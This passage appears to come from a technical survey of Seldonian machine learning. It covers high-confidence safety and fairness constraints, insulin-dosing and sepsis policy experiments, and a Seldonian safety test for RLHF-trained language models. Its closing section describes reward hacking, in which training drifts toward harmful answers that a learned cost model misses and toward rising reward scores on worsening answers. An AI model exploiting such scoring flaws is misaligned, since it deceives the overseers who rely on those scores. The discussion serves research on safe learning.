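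As with the earlier bounds, only D is random here, but the definition of g can itself include a probability. For a classifier that reads tumor scans, g could be the probability of calling a malignant tumor benign, minus 0.001. A classifier is then acceptable if it calls at most 0.1% of malignant tumors benign, and δ limits the chance that the training data lead the algorithm to return an unacceptable one.

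High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI) is the special case with a single constraint,

g(θ) = ρ− − ρ(θ),

where θ is a policy, ρ(θ) its performance and ρ− the performance floor. This g is at most zero exactly when the policy reaches the floor, so the Seldonian constraint is the same as the 2015 definition of a safe algorithm. For a harm that the return doesn't capture, the user can set g to the increase in the expected harm over the current policy, as the same paper does for low blood sugar in a simulated study of insulin dosing.

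### Two formulations that don't work

It might seem simpler to keep searching over solutions and require each one to be safe with high probability. Thomas and colleagues consider two ways of writing this down and reject both. Let S be the set of safe solutions. One version maximizes f(θ) subject to

Pr( θ ∈ S ) ≥ 1 − δ.

But a particular line either has a gap below 0.1 or doesn't, so the probability is 0 or 1, and the constraint just restricts the search to S. The user doesn't know S, which was the original difficulty.

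The other version replaces the probability with a belief B computed from the data:

B( θ ∈ S | D ) ≥ 1 − δ.

For example, the algorithm might accept any solution whose 95% confidence bound satisfies the constraint. This brings back the multiple comparisons problem that HCPI avoids by testing a single candidate. The probability of returning an unsafe solution can be as high as

min{ 1, δ · |Θ| },

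where |Θ| is the number of solutions. With 20 unsafe solutions and δ = 0.05, this limit is already 1, and if the errors are independent, at least one unsafe solution passes in 64% of data sets.

The objection applies to beliefs that come from confidence bounds, but not to Bayesian beliefs based on a prior that matches the distribution of real problems. With such a prior, 5% of the solutions with a 95% posterior probability of being safe are unsafe, however the algorithm found them. But this is an average over problems, whereas the Seldonian constraint has to hold for each distribution of data separately. The Bayesian result also depends on a prior that the user may have no good way to choose.

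### Split, search and test

The general design is the same as HCPI's, except that the candidate passes the held-out test if the upper bound on every g_i is at most zero. Otherwise the algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF).

In the hiring problem, Thomas and colleagues use 20% of the records to search for a candidate solution and 80% to test it. The test pairs each applicant from group A with one from group B and records the difference between their prediction errors. The average difference estimates the gap between the groups' mean prediction errors. The algorithm computes an upper bound on the gap and another on its negative, and returns the candidate solution if both bounds are at most the tolerance ε.

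The search looks for the line with the lowest squared error among those it predicts will pass the safety test. In 2015, candidates that seemed likely to pass often failed, so the newer algorithm doubles the t-test's margin when predicting whether a candidate will pass. The supplement leaves open whether doubling is enough for the algorithm to stop returning NSF (No Solution Found) as the data grow, when a safe solution exists.

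The supplement gives each of the two bounds an error probability of δ/2, which is stricter than the proof requires. A given candidate can exceed the tolerance in only one direction, and it must pass the test for that direction to be returned. If each bound had an error probability of δ, a candidate that exceeds the tolerance would still be returned with probability at most δ. Using δ for each bound would reduce the data that the t-test needs by about 30%.

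In the Seldonian framework, each constraint has its own error probability, so an algorithm with two constraints at 5% may violate at least one of them in up to 10% of data sets. A user who wants both to hold with 95% probability can combine them into one constraint, g = max(g₁, g₂). This is unnecessary if the algorithm tests only a single candidate. A candidate that violates a constraint must pass the test for that constraint to be returned, so the probability of returning it is at most the largest δ_i.

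### When there is no solution

The designer adds NSF to Θ and defines g_i(NSF) to be at most zero so that the constraints allow it. An algorithm that always returns NSF is then trivially Seldonian, so f has to give that algorithm a low value.

Treating NSF as harmless makes sense when the user has an existing rule to go back to, but not when someone has to make a decision and no earlier rule exists. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation may not suit such cases.

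Users can also set constraints that can't all be satisfied. Suppose the employer wants the two groups to have similar mean errors and similar mean predictions. The groups' true mean aptitudes differ by 2, so the gap in mean predictions and the gap in mean errors always differ by 2, and they can't both be below 1 in absolute value. A Seldonian algorithm should then return NSF with high probability. The employer can't tell from NSF alone whether the constraints conflict or whether more data would help, and the supplement lists better explanations of NSF as an open problem.

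### Exact and approximate guarantees

A quasi-Seldonian algorithm's guarantee is only approximate, but it can need far less data. In the hiring problem, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the version of the algorithm that uses Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 applicants before it returned a solution more than half the time. The quasi-Seldonian version, which uses Student's t-test and has a margin that doesn't depend on the range of the errors, needed about 10,000.

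In 200 trials at each data size, the exact version never returned a line with a gap above 0.1, and the approximate version did so less often than the allowed 5%. The constraint made both less accurate. A line's gap is twice the difference between 1 and its slope, so keeping the gap within 0.1 requires a slope of at least 0.95 instead of 0.67, which raises the mean squared error from 0.67 to about 0.91.

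Thomas and colleagues want designers of quasi-Seldonian algorithms to state their false assumptions. They also object to designers declaring that an algorithm is only for normally distributed averages so they can call its approximate guarantee exact. Real averages are only approximately normal, so this restriction would exclude the problems people use the algorithm for.

### Bounding an expression the user types

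A general algorithm must be able to bound a g that its designer has never seen. If the user can supply an unbiased estimate of g from each record, the algorithm can use these estimates directly. Many fairness measures are ratios of averages, which usually have no such estimate. Thomas and colleagues let the user write g as an expression made of simple rates. Their algorithm then computes a confidence interval for each rate and combines the intervals into a bound on g.

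Suppose the test data contain 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the candidate classifier gives a positive prediction to 600 of the men and 560 of the women. The algorithm needs a lower and an upper bound on each group's positive rate, so it divides δ = 0.05 by four. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(4/0.05)/2,000), or 0.047. With probability at least 95%, the men's positive rate is between 0.553 and 0.647 and the women's is between 0.513 and 0.607.

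If the user has typed

g = |PR(men) − PR(women)| − 0.15,

where PR is the positive rate, the largest possible difference is 0.647 − 0.513 = 0.134. The upper bound on g is −0.016, and the candidate passes. Another user might require the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher one:

g = 0.8 − min{ PR(men)/PR(women), PR(women)/PR(men) }.

The smallest possible ratio is 0.513/0.647 = 0.793, so the upper bound on g is 0.007 and the candidate fails, although the observed ratio is 0.93.

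Combining intervals is convenient, but it gives a looser bound than necessary because it assumes that both rates could be as far off as possible in opposite directions. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference would give an upper bound of 0.101 instead of 0.134. The result can even depend on how the user writes the expression. If x is the men's rate and y is the women's, x/(x + y) and 1/(1 + y/x) are equal, but combining the intervals step by step gives an upper bound of 0.607 for the first form and 0.558 for the second. The bounds differ because x appears twice in the first form, and the method allows the two appearances to take different values. A user who set a limit of 0.6 would therefore get NSF with the first form and a classifier with the second.

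### Predicting students' grades

For a test on real data, Thomas and colleagues used the records of 43,303 students in Brazil. They predicted each student's grade point average in the first three semesters of university, on a four-point scale, from nine entrance exam scores. The constraint required the mean errors for men and women to differ by at most 0.05 with about 95% probability. They made each student's prediction with a model trained on all the other students.

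| Method | Women's mean error minus men's |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Penalty with λ = 1 | −0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian with a penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian with a penalty, λ = 1 | 0.01 |

The three standard methods predicted grades that were too low for women and too high for men. The quasi-Seldonian versions kept the difference between the average prediction errors for men and women within 0.05, with a slightly higher squared error, and never returned NSF. They didn't use gender to make predictions, so they could only reduce the difference by giving more weight to those of the nine exams on which women did relatively better.

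The experiment shows that the constraint can be met on real data with a small loss of accuracy. It provides little evidence about the 95% guarantee, because any two of the 43,303 training sets differ by only one student. The successes are therefore not independent and amount to a single one.

### Five definitions of fairness

A second experiment with the same students does measure an error rate. The classifiers predicted whether a student's average would be at least 3.0, under one of five constraints:

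| Definition | Requirement for men and women |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact | The lower positive rate is at least 80% of the higher |
| Demographic parity | Positive rates differ by at most 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | False negative rates differ by at most 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | False positive rates differ by at most 0.2 |
| Equalized odds | The differences in false negative and false positive rates add up to at most 0.35 |

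Thomas and colleagues ran 250 trials for each data size, drawing a new training set each time and checking the classifier on a larger set of other students. They compared an exact version and a t-test version of their algorithm with standard classifiers and with two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints. Both versions violated the constraint in fewer than 5% of trials for every definition and data size. The standard classifiers were usually unfair. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints each failed on at least one definition, and with small training sets they often failed even on definitions they were designed for.

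This comparison is partly uneven. The Fairlearn code used in 2019 could enforce only demographic parity and equalized odds, so for the other three definitions it enforced equalized odds instead. Fairness Constraints limits a proxy for disparate impact. The Seldonian algorithms could also return NSF, which never counts as a violation, while their competitors had to return a classifier however little data they had. On small data sets, much of the Seldonian advantage comes from returning NSF. A competitor could get the same protection by adding a held-out test, and the supplement suggests using Fairlearn inside a Seldonian algorithm.

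*Tutorial E*, from the team behind the Seldonian ML software, later repeated the experiment with 50 trials for each data size, a newer version of Fairlearn and a demographic parity tolerance of 0.2. It included only the t-test version of the Seldonian algorithm, which satisfied the constraints at every data size but needed more data than its competitors to reach its best accuracy. Fairlearn did much better than in 2019, reaching nearly the best possible accuracy with almost any amount of data, but it still violated the constraints. For disparate impact, it did so with high probability at most data sizes. Even zero failures in 50 trials would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 6%, so the rerun is better evidence for the general pattern than for the 5% limit.

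### The Seldonian Toolkit

*Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, 2023) describes free software that makes these methods available to programmers. It has three parts. The Engine runs the split, search and test. The Experiments library trains models on data sets of increasing size and plots their accuracy, how often the algorithm returns a solution and how often that solution violates the constraint. A graphical interface lets users assemble constraints from blocks, including five ready-made fairness definitions. A typical constraint is

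abs((PR | [Male]) − (PR | [Female])) − 0.15 ≤ 0.

Hoag and colleagues demonstrate the plots on synthetic house prices, requiring predictions to be about equally accurate in two zip codes. Ordinary linear regression always violated this constraint. The Engine needed about 1,000 records before it could return a model, and its models were less accurate than linear regression but never violated the constraint.

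According to Seldonian ML, the toolkit currently supports only quasi-Seldonian algorithms, so its stated error probabilities are approximate, although its guarantees have been described as provable. The approximation matters most for rare harms.

The project's website, Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, lists other limits. The Engine can train models with a fixed set of adjustable numbers, such as linear models and neural networks, but not random forests or support vector machines. The graphical interface only helps with writing constraints, though according to the site, future versions will let users train and evaluate models without programming. Much of the documented use is educational. In 2023, six groups of graduate students were trying the toolkit on their own problems. Lacy's *Example*, a winning entry in the project's student competition that year, used it to predict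 breast cancer recurrence fairly for women before and after menopause.

### What moves to the designer

Thomas and colleagues say their framework shifts the burden of ensuring good behavior from an algorithm's user to its designer. On UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* website, Thomas defends the shift by arguing that machine learning misbehaves too often for a few irresponsible users to be the cause. He says researchers should ask how a better design would have let the user avoid the problem.

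With a Seldonian algorithm, the user no longer has to work out which solutions satisfy the constraint, or how much to allow for unlucky data. In the student experiment, a penalty with λ = 0.1 barely changed the gap and one with λ = 1 nearly removed it, but the user would have had to analyse the data to find this out. The tolerance ε = 0.05 is in grade points, so a university can discuss it before seeing any data. For policies, the user may only need to label past outcomes as harmful or not.

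But the user now depends on the designer's mathematics and would have difficulty checking it. The published pseudocode for the exact hiring algorithm takes the range of a single prediction error as input, then uses it as the range of the difference between two errors, which can be twice as wide. Implemented literally, the algorithm uses half the margin that Hoeffding's inequality requires. The inequality is so conservative that the smaller margin may never cause a visible failure, but the guarantee as written would not be exact. Machine-checked proofs of Seldonian guarantees, which Seldonian ML lists among the follow-up research, could catch such mistakes.

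The user still has to supply representative data, choose δ and the tolerance, and provide a fallback. The hardest task is choosing g. Equal mean errors and equal mean predictions can both seem fair, but they're incompatible in the hiring problem. The tolerance matters as much. A classifier that gives positive predictions to 60% of men and 45% of women barely meets the demographic parity constraint in the student experiment, but the ratio of the two rates, 0.75, violates the disparate impact constraint.

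An algorithm can also satisfy g in ways the user wouldn't accept. A lender could approve 40% of men after a careful check of their finances and 40% of women by lottery. The approval rates would be equal, so with enough data the test would pass at any tolerance. A constraint on gender also doesn't protect groups defined by race or age, which need their own constraints. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't give machines morality or human-like values, and doesn't prevent undesirable behavior that the user never considered.

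The NeurIPS meta-review of *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), a later paper on attacks against these algorithms, raised a similar concern. It recommended acceptance but suggested warning casual readers that a mathematical guarantee doesn't replace a field's own safety requirements, and that diabetes treatment would still need medical oversight. The 2019 supplement had already left such judgements to practitioners, who would have to decide, for example, whether a slight increase in mildly low blood sugar is acceptable in return for a significant reduction in high blood sugar, and what "slight" and "significant" mean in numbers.

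## Safety and fairness constraints on decision policies

To constrain a harm that the return doesn't capture, the user gives each logged trajectory a second score and tests that score as well. In the *Science* article of 2019, Thomas and colleagues write the constraint as

g(θ) = E[ r′(H) | θ₀ ] − E[ r′(H) | θ ].

H is a trajectory, which the article calls a history. θ₀ is the policy that produced the log, θ is the proposed policy, and r′ is a second return that is low when the harm occurs. In the simplest case, r′(H) is −1 if the harm occurred and 0 if it didn't, so g(θ) is the increase in the probability of harm from θ₀ to θ.

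Importance sampling works for this score as it does for the ordinary return. If a trajectory has weight w and harm h = −r′(H), the quantity wh − h has expected value g(θ), provided the log covers every action the new policy might take.

### A policy that earns more and harms more

Suppose a clinic has records of 10,000 meals eaten by patients with diabetes. Half the meals were large, and before each meal the current policy chose a standard or a high dose of insulin with equal probability. The reward is 1 if the patient's blood sugar stays in the target range, and the harm is 1 if it falls dangerously low.

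| Meal | Dose | Records | In target range | Dangerously low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | High | 2,500 | 90% | 2% |
| Large | Standard | 2,500 | 50% | 2% |
| Small | High | 2,500 | 80% | 10% |
| Small | Standard | 2,500 | 70% | 2% |

Policy A gives the high dose 90% of the time. Policy B gives it 90% of the time before large meals and 10% of the time before small ones.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected harm | g |
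|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.725 | 0.040 | 0 |
| A | 0.825 | 0.056 | 0.016 |
| B | 0.785 | 0.024 | −0.016 |

A search for the highest reward selects policy A, which easily passes a test that only compares its reward with the baseline's but fails the harm test. Of the 400 meals followed by dangerously low blood sugar, 300 came with a high dose, which has weight 1.8 under policy A, and 100 came with a standard dose, which has weight 0.2. The average of wh − h is therefore (300 × 0.8 − 100 × 0.8)/10,000 = 0.016, and the t-test's 95% upper bound is about 0.019. For policy B, the same calculation gives an estimate of −0.016 and an upper bound of about −0.013, so B passes.

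The clinic could instead subtract a penalty λ from the reward for each dangerous low. B would then score higher than A only if λ were above 1.25, and the clinic would need the table to calculate that threshold.

If the data matched the table exactly, B would need about 270 records to pass with the t-test and about 2,100 with Maurer and Pontil's exact inequality.

### From logged histories to a tested policy

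The reinforcement learning algorithm in the *Science* article's supplement differs from the 2015 method in two ways. First, the user supplies a short list of l candidates, and the algorithm tests all of them on the whole log instead of splitting the data to find and test a single candidate. Second, each candidate is a probability distribution over policies. At the start of each history, the system draws one policy from the distribution and follows it to the end. The importance weight is then a single ratio rather than a product over time steps: the probability of drawing that policy under the candidate distribution divided by its probability under the original one.

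The procedure has five steps:

1. For each logged history, record which policy the system drew, the ordinary return r and the harm score r′.
2. Compute an upper confidence bound β on the average r′ under the current distribution.
3. For each candidate, compute the importance-weighted values of r′ and a lower confidence bound on their mean.
4. Keep the candidate if its lower bound is at least β.
5. Return the remaining candidate with the highest estimated return, or NSF if none remains.

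Each of the l + 1 bounds has error probability δ/(l + 1). With 27 candidates and δ = 0.05, each margin is about 2.9 standard errors on a large log, compared with 1.6 for a single bound. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend the algorithm mainly for users with a few ideas about how to improve the current policy.

The algorithm computes all the bounds with Student's t-test. It is quasi-Seldonian because the test assumes that averages are normally distributed. Hoeffding's inequality would give an exact guarantee but would usually need much more data.

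Step 5 doesn't compare the selected policy's return with the current policy's, so a policy could pass the harm test and still have a lower return than the one it replaces. A user who wants to guard against both harm and a lower return can add a second constraint on the ordinary return.

### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body doesn't make enough insulin to keep blood sugar down. Patients inject insulin before meals, but too much can cause confusion, coma or death. A program called a bolus calculator recommends the dose:

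dose = (blood sugar − 108)/CF + (carbohydrates in the meal)/CR.

The target is 108 milligrams per decilitre. CF and CR are settings that someone has to tune for each patient, and a lower CR means larger doses before meals.

The patient was adult#003 in a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in pre-clinical testing. Each history covered one day, with three meals of random size at random times. The initial policy drew a new pair of settings every day, with CR between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15. This range includes nearly optimal settings, with CR around 10, and dangerous ones, with CR around 8.5. The 27 candidates were smaller rectangles inside the range, each with a quarter of its area.

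The ordinary return averaged a penalty over every minute of the day. For blood sugar b, the penalty was (b − 108)²/1,623 below the target and half that value for the same distance above it. The harm score r′ used only the part below the target. The comparison algorithm estimated the return of all 27 candidates by importance sampling and picked the one with the highest estimate. It had no constraint, but its objective already penalised low blood sugar twice as heavily as high blood sugar.

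Thomas and colleagues ran both algorithms 200 times for each amount of data, from 5 days to a year, with δ = 0.05. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that increased low blood sugar. It found a new policy in some trials after one month, and in every trial after about 180 days. Every policy it returned also had a higher expected return than the initial one. With little data, the unconstrained algorithm often chose policies that increased low blood sugar, and some of these had a lower return as well. (The 2017 version, also by Thomas and colleagues, reported that improvement took three to six months of data. The published article gives one to five.)

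With no failures in 200 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1.5%, well within the allowed 5%. But returning NSF also counts as safe. After about 75 days of data, at least 95% of the unconstrained algorithm's choices were safe too, and the quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return policies frequently around then. Thomas and colleagues take this as evidence that the guarantee has little downside. The timing also suggests that the constraint prevented harm mostly by keeping the initial policy for roughly the first two months.

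The study is also an easy case for importance sampling. A candidate that covers a quarter of the range gives weight 4 to days whose settings fall inside its rectangle and weight 0 to the rest. The algorithm drops the days with weight 0 and rescales the other weights, so the estimate is a plain average over the days inside the rectangle, about 15 out of every 60. To reduce the noise further, Thomas and colleagues used predictions from a second simulated patient, much as a doubly robust estimator uses a model. Without these predictions, the algorithm sometimes increased low blood sugar, though in well under 5% of trials.

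They repeated the experiment with other constraints, running 32 trials for each. When the harm was time spent below 70 milligrams per decilitre, the algorithm needed more data, probably because fewer readings counted towards the harm. When it was time spent above 180, the algorithm returned NSF in every trial because every candidate either increased that time or lowered the return. The original constraint on low blood sugar had often led to more time with high blood sugar, since the larger doses that reduce high blood sugar also make low blood sugar more common. With a different initial range, which led to too much time with both high and low blood sugar, the algorithm reduced both.

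In tests on all ten of the simulator's adult patients, the observed failure rate was well below 5% for every patient and constraint. Each patient had only 32 trials, however, so even no failures for one patient would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 9%.

### From the simulator to a patient

The 95% guarantee applies to one individual, an advantage over a trial that shows only that a treatment works on average across a population. But for a real person, the guarantee would depend on conditions that were built into the simulation.

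The simulated patient's body responded to insulin the same way all year, and each day was drawn independently of the others. According to the supplement, repeated episodes of low blood sugar make it harder for people to notice the next one, so a bad week can make later weeks more dangerous. The simulation also left out exercise, and its dose formula did not account for insulin still active from earlier injections. Thomas and colleagues say their algorithm is not meant for direct clinical use and recommend more realistic simulations before any clinical application.

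Collecting the log is also risky, because someone has to vary the doses. In the simulation, settings were drawn for months from a range with dangerous values at one end. The constraint doesn't cover harm during this period. It also compares the new policy with the varied doses rather than with the best fixed settings a doctor might have chosen, so a policy can pass without being safer than ordinary care.

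### RobinHood and fairness between groups

A fairness constraint usually compares groups of people under the new policy. Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, handle such constraints for one-step decisions with an algorithm called RobinHood. A user might require, for example, that men and women get similar average rewards R:

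g(θ) = | E[R | women] − E[R | men] | − ε.

RobinHood estimates each average by importance sampling from that group's records. It then computes confidence intervals and combines them into an upper bound on g, as the Seldonian classifiers do. In the experiments, it used 40% of its training data to choose a candidate and 60% to test it.

Its first theorem is the usual Seldonian guarantee. The second shows that if some policy does better than the constraint requires, the probability of returning NSF falls to zero as the log grows. The *Science* supplement had left this question open for its regression algorithm. RobinHood's search doubles the margins in the same way, but the effect disappears as the log grows because the margins shrink to zero. The proof assumes that the search always finds the highest-scoring candidate, which RobinHood's general-purpose optimizer can't guarantee.

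One of the three applications was a tutoring system. Metevier and colleagues invented an arithmetic operation, A$B, in which A/10 is rounded up and then multiplied by B (so 16$4 is 8), and gave people a tutorial followed by ten questions. One tutorial explained the operation correctly to men and gave women a wrong definition. The researchers reweighted the 2,581 participants so that men made up 80%. With so few women, a tutorial that misleads all of them lowers the average score relatively little, so maximising the average does little to rule it out.

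The other applications used German credit records and data on reoffending released by the news organisation ProPublica. In a lending test with 50 trials, RobinHood's failure rate stayed within the allowed 5%, and Metevier and colleagues report similar results elsewhere. When they required approval rates for men and women to differ by at most 0.23, algorithms without the safety test also soon returned fair policies as the training set grew, because the most profitable policies already met the constraint. That lending test therefore shows a benefit only for small training sets.

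Choosing g is difficult here too, because comparing groups' outcomes directly can be unreasonable. In 2015, the mean income was $75,847 in Maryland and $40,593 in Mississippi, and no course on personal finance could close that gap. Metevier and colleagues suggest comparing each group's result with the best that any available policy could achieve for that group. The best policy is unknown, but the user can compute a 1 − δ upper bound for each policy and take the highest. The user doesn't need to divide δ among the policies, because the highest bound is at least as high as the best policy's own bound and so can be too low only if that one is too low.

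The paper's constraint for equalized odds presumably contains a slip. It should compare women's error rates with men's, but it compares women's false positive rate with men's true positive rate, and women's true positive rate with men's false positive rate. A lender that made no mistakes would fail this constraint by a wide margin, while one that approved loans at random would pass. A Seldonian algorithm would still enforce it, because such algorithms enforce whatever formula the user enters.

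A bank never learns whether the loan applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can estimate error rates from its log only if it approves some applicants of every type.

In the NeurIPS reviews of *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (2019), one reviewer objected to the claim that RobinHood returns "fair" solutions. The reviewer saw the contribution as ensuring that a model has certain statistical properties, with fairness measures as examples, which describes the theorem more accurately. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) says that maximizing overall reward can create or widen gaps in reward between groups. It also criticises RobinHood's optimizer as hard to use on large data sets with many variables. The optimizer searches for candidate solutions, so a better one could replace it without affecting the safety proof.

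### Several rewards over many steps

RobinHood handles only one-step decisions, and the diabetes algorithm avoids long products of weights by drawing a policy once per history. For longer sequences with a fully recorded state, Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, extend the approach that stays close to the baseline where data are scarce. Their user has several rewards, such as speed and safety, and the new policy π must be about as good as the baseline πb on each one:

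Pr( ρ_k(π) ≥ ρ_k(πb) − ζ for every k ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ρ_k is performance measured by reward k and ζ is the slack. They define this probability in Bayesian terms, given the data.

The user also sets a weight λ_k for each reward, and the algorithm maximises the weighted sum in the estimated model. Two limits apply in every state s:

Σ_a e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − πb(a|s)| ≤ ε and Σ_a π(a|s) · A_k(s, a) ≥ 0 for every k.

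Here e(s, a) bounds the model's error. The bound is large for actions that are rare in the log, so the first limit allows only small changes to their probabilities. A_k(s, a) is the estimated gain in reward k from taking action a once and then returning to the baseline. The second limit rules out any change with an estimated loss in even one reward. If the user chooses the weights badly, they may miss improvements, but a large gain in one reward still can't offset an estimated loss in another.

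The theorem limits the loss on each reward to ε · Vmax/(1 − γ), where Vmax is the largest magnitude a value can have. The experiments used γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, 0.1 or 1, which gives limits of 1, 10 or 100 times Vmax, although no loss can exceed twice Vmax. As with the original SPIBB, the evidence for safety at practical settings comes from experiments.

Satija and colleagues ran the main test on 100 random 10×10 grids. One reward was for reaching a goal quickly, and the other penalised time spent in pits. They used four baselines of different quality, three choices of weights and between 10 and 2,000 trajectories. They set δ to 0.1 and counted a run as a failure if the new policy was worse than the baseline on either reward. Maximising the weighted sum without constraints failed often, however much data there was. Adding only the second limit still led to many failures on small data sets.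 Multi-Objective SPIBB kept the average failure rate below 10%, although the rate was higher with ε = 1 than with ε = 0.1.

The experiments also included a multi-reward form of HCPI, which gives each of d rewards an error probability of δ/d. Its failure rate was also below 10%, but it improved less on the baseline than Multi-Objective SPIBB with a tuned ε. The published formula for this version reintroduces the multiple comparisons problem because it searches for the best policy among all those that pass on the test data.

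Finally, Satija and colleagues used the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states and the treatments into 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. The other subtracted 10 for every treatment that doctors had used fewer than ten times in the patient's state. The table gives doubly robust estimates on held-out patients.

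| Policy | Survival return | Penalty for rare treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Unconstrained, survival only | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Multi-Objective SPIBB, survival only | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Unconstrained, equal weights | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Multi-Objective SPIBB, equal weights | 86.8 | 2.5 |

The unconstrained policy, optimized only for survival, doubled the use of rare treatments. Doctors usually gave no vasopressors in 722 of the 750 states, but this policy recommended them in 562 of those 722, often in large doses. Multi-Objective SPIBB with equal weights recommended them in 93. Equal weights also worked well without any constraint, which Satija and colleagues describe as a rare, lucky choice of weights.

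These figures can't show that any of the policies would save lives. Ignoring discounting, a return of 97.7 means almost 99% of patients survive, compared with 82% under the doctors. It is hard to believe that changing only fluids and vasopressors could produce such a large gain, which suggests the estimates are too high for policies that differ greatly from the doctors'. Satija and colleagues warn against reading the results as a sign that the policies are ready for intensive care.

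## Safety tests for language models and existing policies

A language model can answer last year's questions again without any user seeing the answers, whereas a hospital can't find out how last year's patients would have fared under a new policy. A safety test for a language model can therefore use the candidate's own answers and needs no importance weights. The difficult step is deciding whether each new answer is harmful.

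### Separate models for reward and cost

A language model is a policy whose state is the user's prompt and whose action is the whole answer. Developers commonly adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and another neural network, the reward model, learns a score r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x that predicts their choices:

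Pr( people prefer y₁ to y₂ ) = 1 / ( 1 + e^( r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁) ) ).

Reinforcement learning then raises the language model's average score. A penalty keeps the model close to the original, because training on the score alone makes the answers worse.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user wants help with something dangerous, so Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, collects separate comparisons for each instead of combining them in a single score. It trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness, then maximizes the average reward while trying to keep the average cost at or below zero. It doesn't limit the probability that the finished model's average cost is above zero.

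Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a Seldonian test. Their method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), has four steps:

1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a test set of m prompts.
2. Train a candidate to maximize reward, subject to (average cost) + K · S ≤ τ, where S is the standard deviation of the costs and τ is the user's limit.
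3. Have the candidate answer every test prompt, and score the answers with the cost model.
4. Compute an upper bound on the average cost, U = C̄ + t · S/√m. Return the candidate if U ≤ τ, and NSF otherwise.

Here C̄ is the average cost on the test prompts and t is the t-test's multiplier (1.28 for δ = 0.1 and a large m). The constraint in step 2 is deliberately pessimistic. For training batches of B answers, K is about 4t/√B + 2t/√m, which is about 0.5 if B is 128, m is 4,000 and δ is 0.1. With these values, training aims for an average cost half a standard deviation below the limit, while the test requires a margin of only a fiftieth of a standard deviation.

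Suppose the 4,000 test answers have an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 4. With δ = 0.1 and τ = 0, the bound is

−0.5 + 1.28 × 4/√4,000 = −0.42,

and the candidate passes. With only 40 prompts and the same average and standard deviation, the bound would be about 0.33 and the result NSF.

The test in the published pseudocode leaves out τ and compares the bound with zero, which is correct only when τ is zero. With τ = −12, code that follows the pseudocode exactly could return a model with an average cost of −1.

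HC-RLHF is quasi-Seldonian because it uses a t-test, but an appendix gives a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality instead. With that version, if the costs lay between −20 and 20, the margin in the example would be 0.68 and the candidate would fail. The candidate would need about 7,400 prompts to pass, compared with just over 100 with the t-test.

### Results on three small models

Chittepu and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMa3.2-3B, open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. To measure the failure rate, they ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with resampled training sets of 1,000 records and δ = 0.1. All 30 candidates passed the test, and none exceeded the cost limit on a large held-out set. If the trials were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 9.5%, just under the allowed 10%. But because the test rejected no candidates,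 the experiment shows more about the pessimistic training than about the test.

Another experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on LLaMa3.2-3B at five limits (τ = 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), with 72,000 training records and 4,000 for the test. HC-RLHF returned a model that met the limit in all five cases, while Safe RLHF missed it at −9 and −12. There was only one trial at each limit, as the paper acknowledges, so these results can't establish a failure rate for either method.

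The table compares the two methods' answers. An answer counts as safe if its learned cost is below zero. The last two columns come from GPT-4o-mini, which judged answers to 100 unseen prompts.

| Model | HC-RLHF answers rated safe | HC-RLHF has higher reward when both answers are safe | More helpful: HC-RLHF / Safe RLHF / tie | More harmless: HC-RLHF / Safe RLHF / tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 98–99% | – | – | – |
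| Qwen2.5-3B | 97–98% | 92% | 57 / 29 / 14 | 49 / 33 / 18 |
| LLaMa3.2-3B | 99% | 70% | 55 / 30 / 15 | 46 / 29 / 25 |

The outside judge's ratings are stronger evidence of a gain in helpfulness than in harmlessness. If the two methods were equally harmless, a split as uneven as 46 to 29 would occur about 6% of the time, and one as uneven as 49 to 33 about 10% of the time. For helpfulness, both figures are below 1%. The safety gain is larger when measured by the learned cost model, which classifies far fewer of HC-RLHF's answers as harmful, but HC-RLHF was trained to satisfy that same model.

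### A low learned cost can hide harm

The theorem bounds the average of C, which is only a learned prediction of what people would call harmful. Suppose the cost model assigns a low cost to dangerous medical advice when it is politely phrased. Training for high reward and low cost can then favour such answers, and the test will pass them because it uses the same cost model. Held-out prompts protect against a lucky choice of prompts, but not against errors in the scoring, and adding more of them only makes the estimate of the average predicted cost more precise. Chittepu and colleagues describe a similar problem with reward models, where the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

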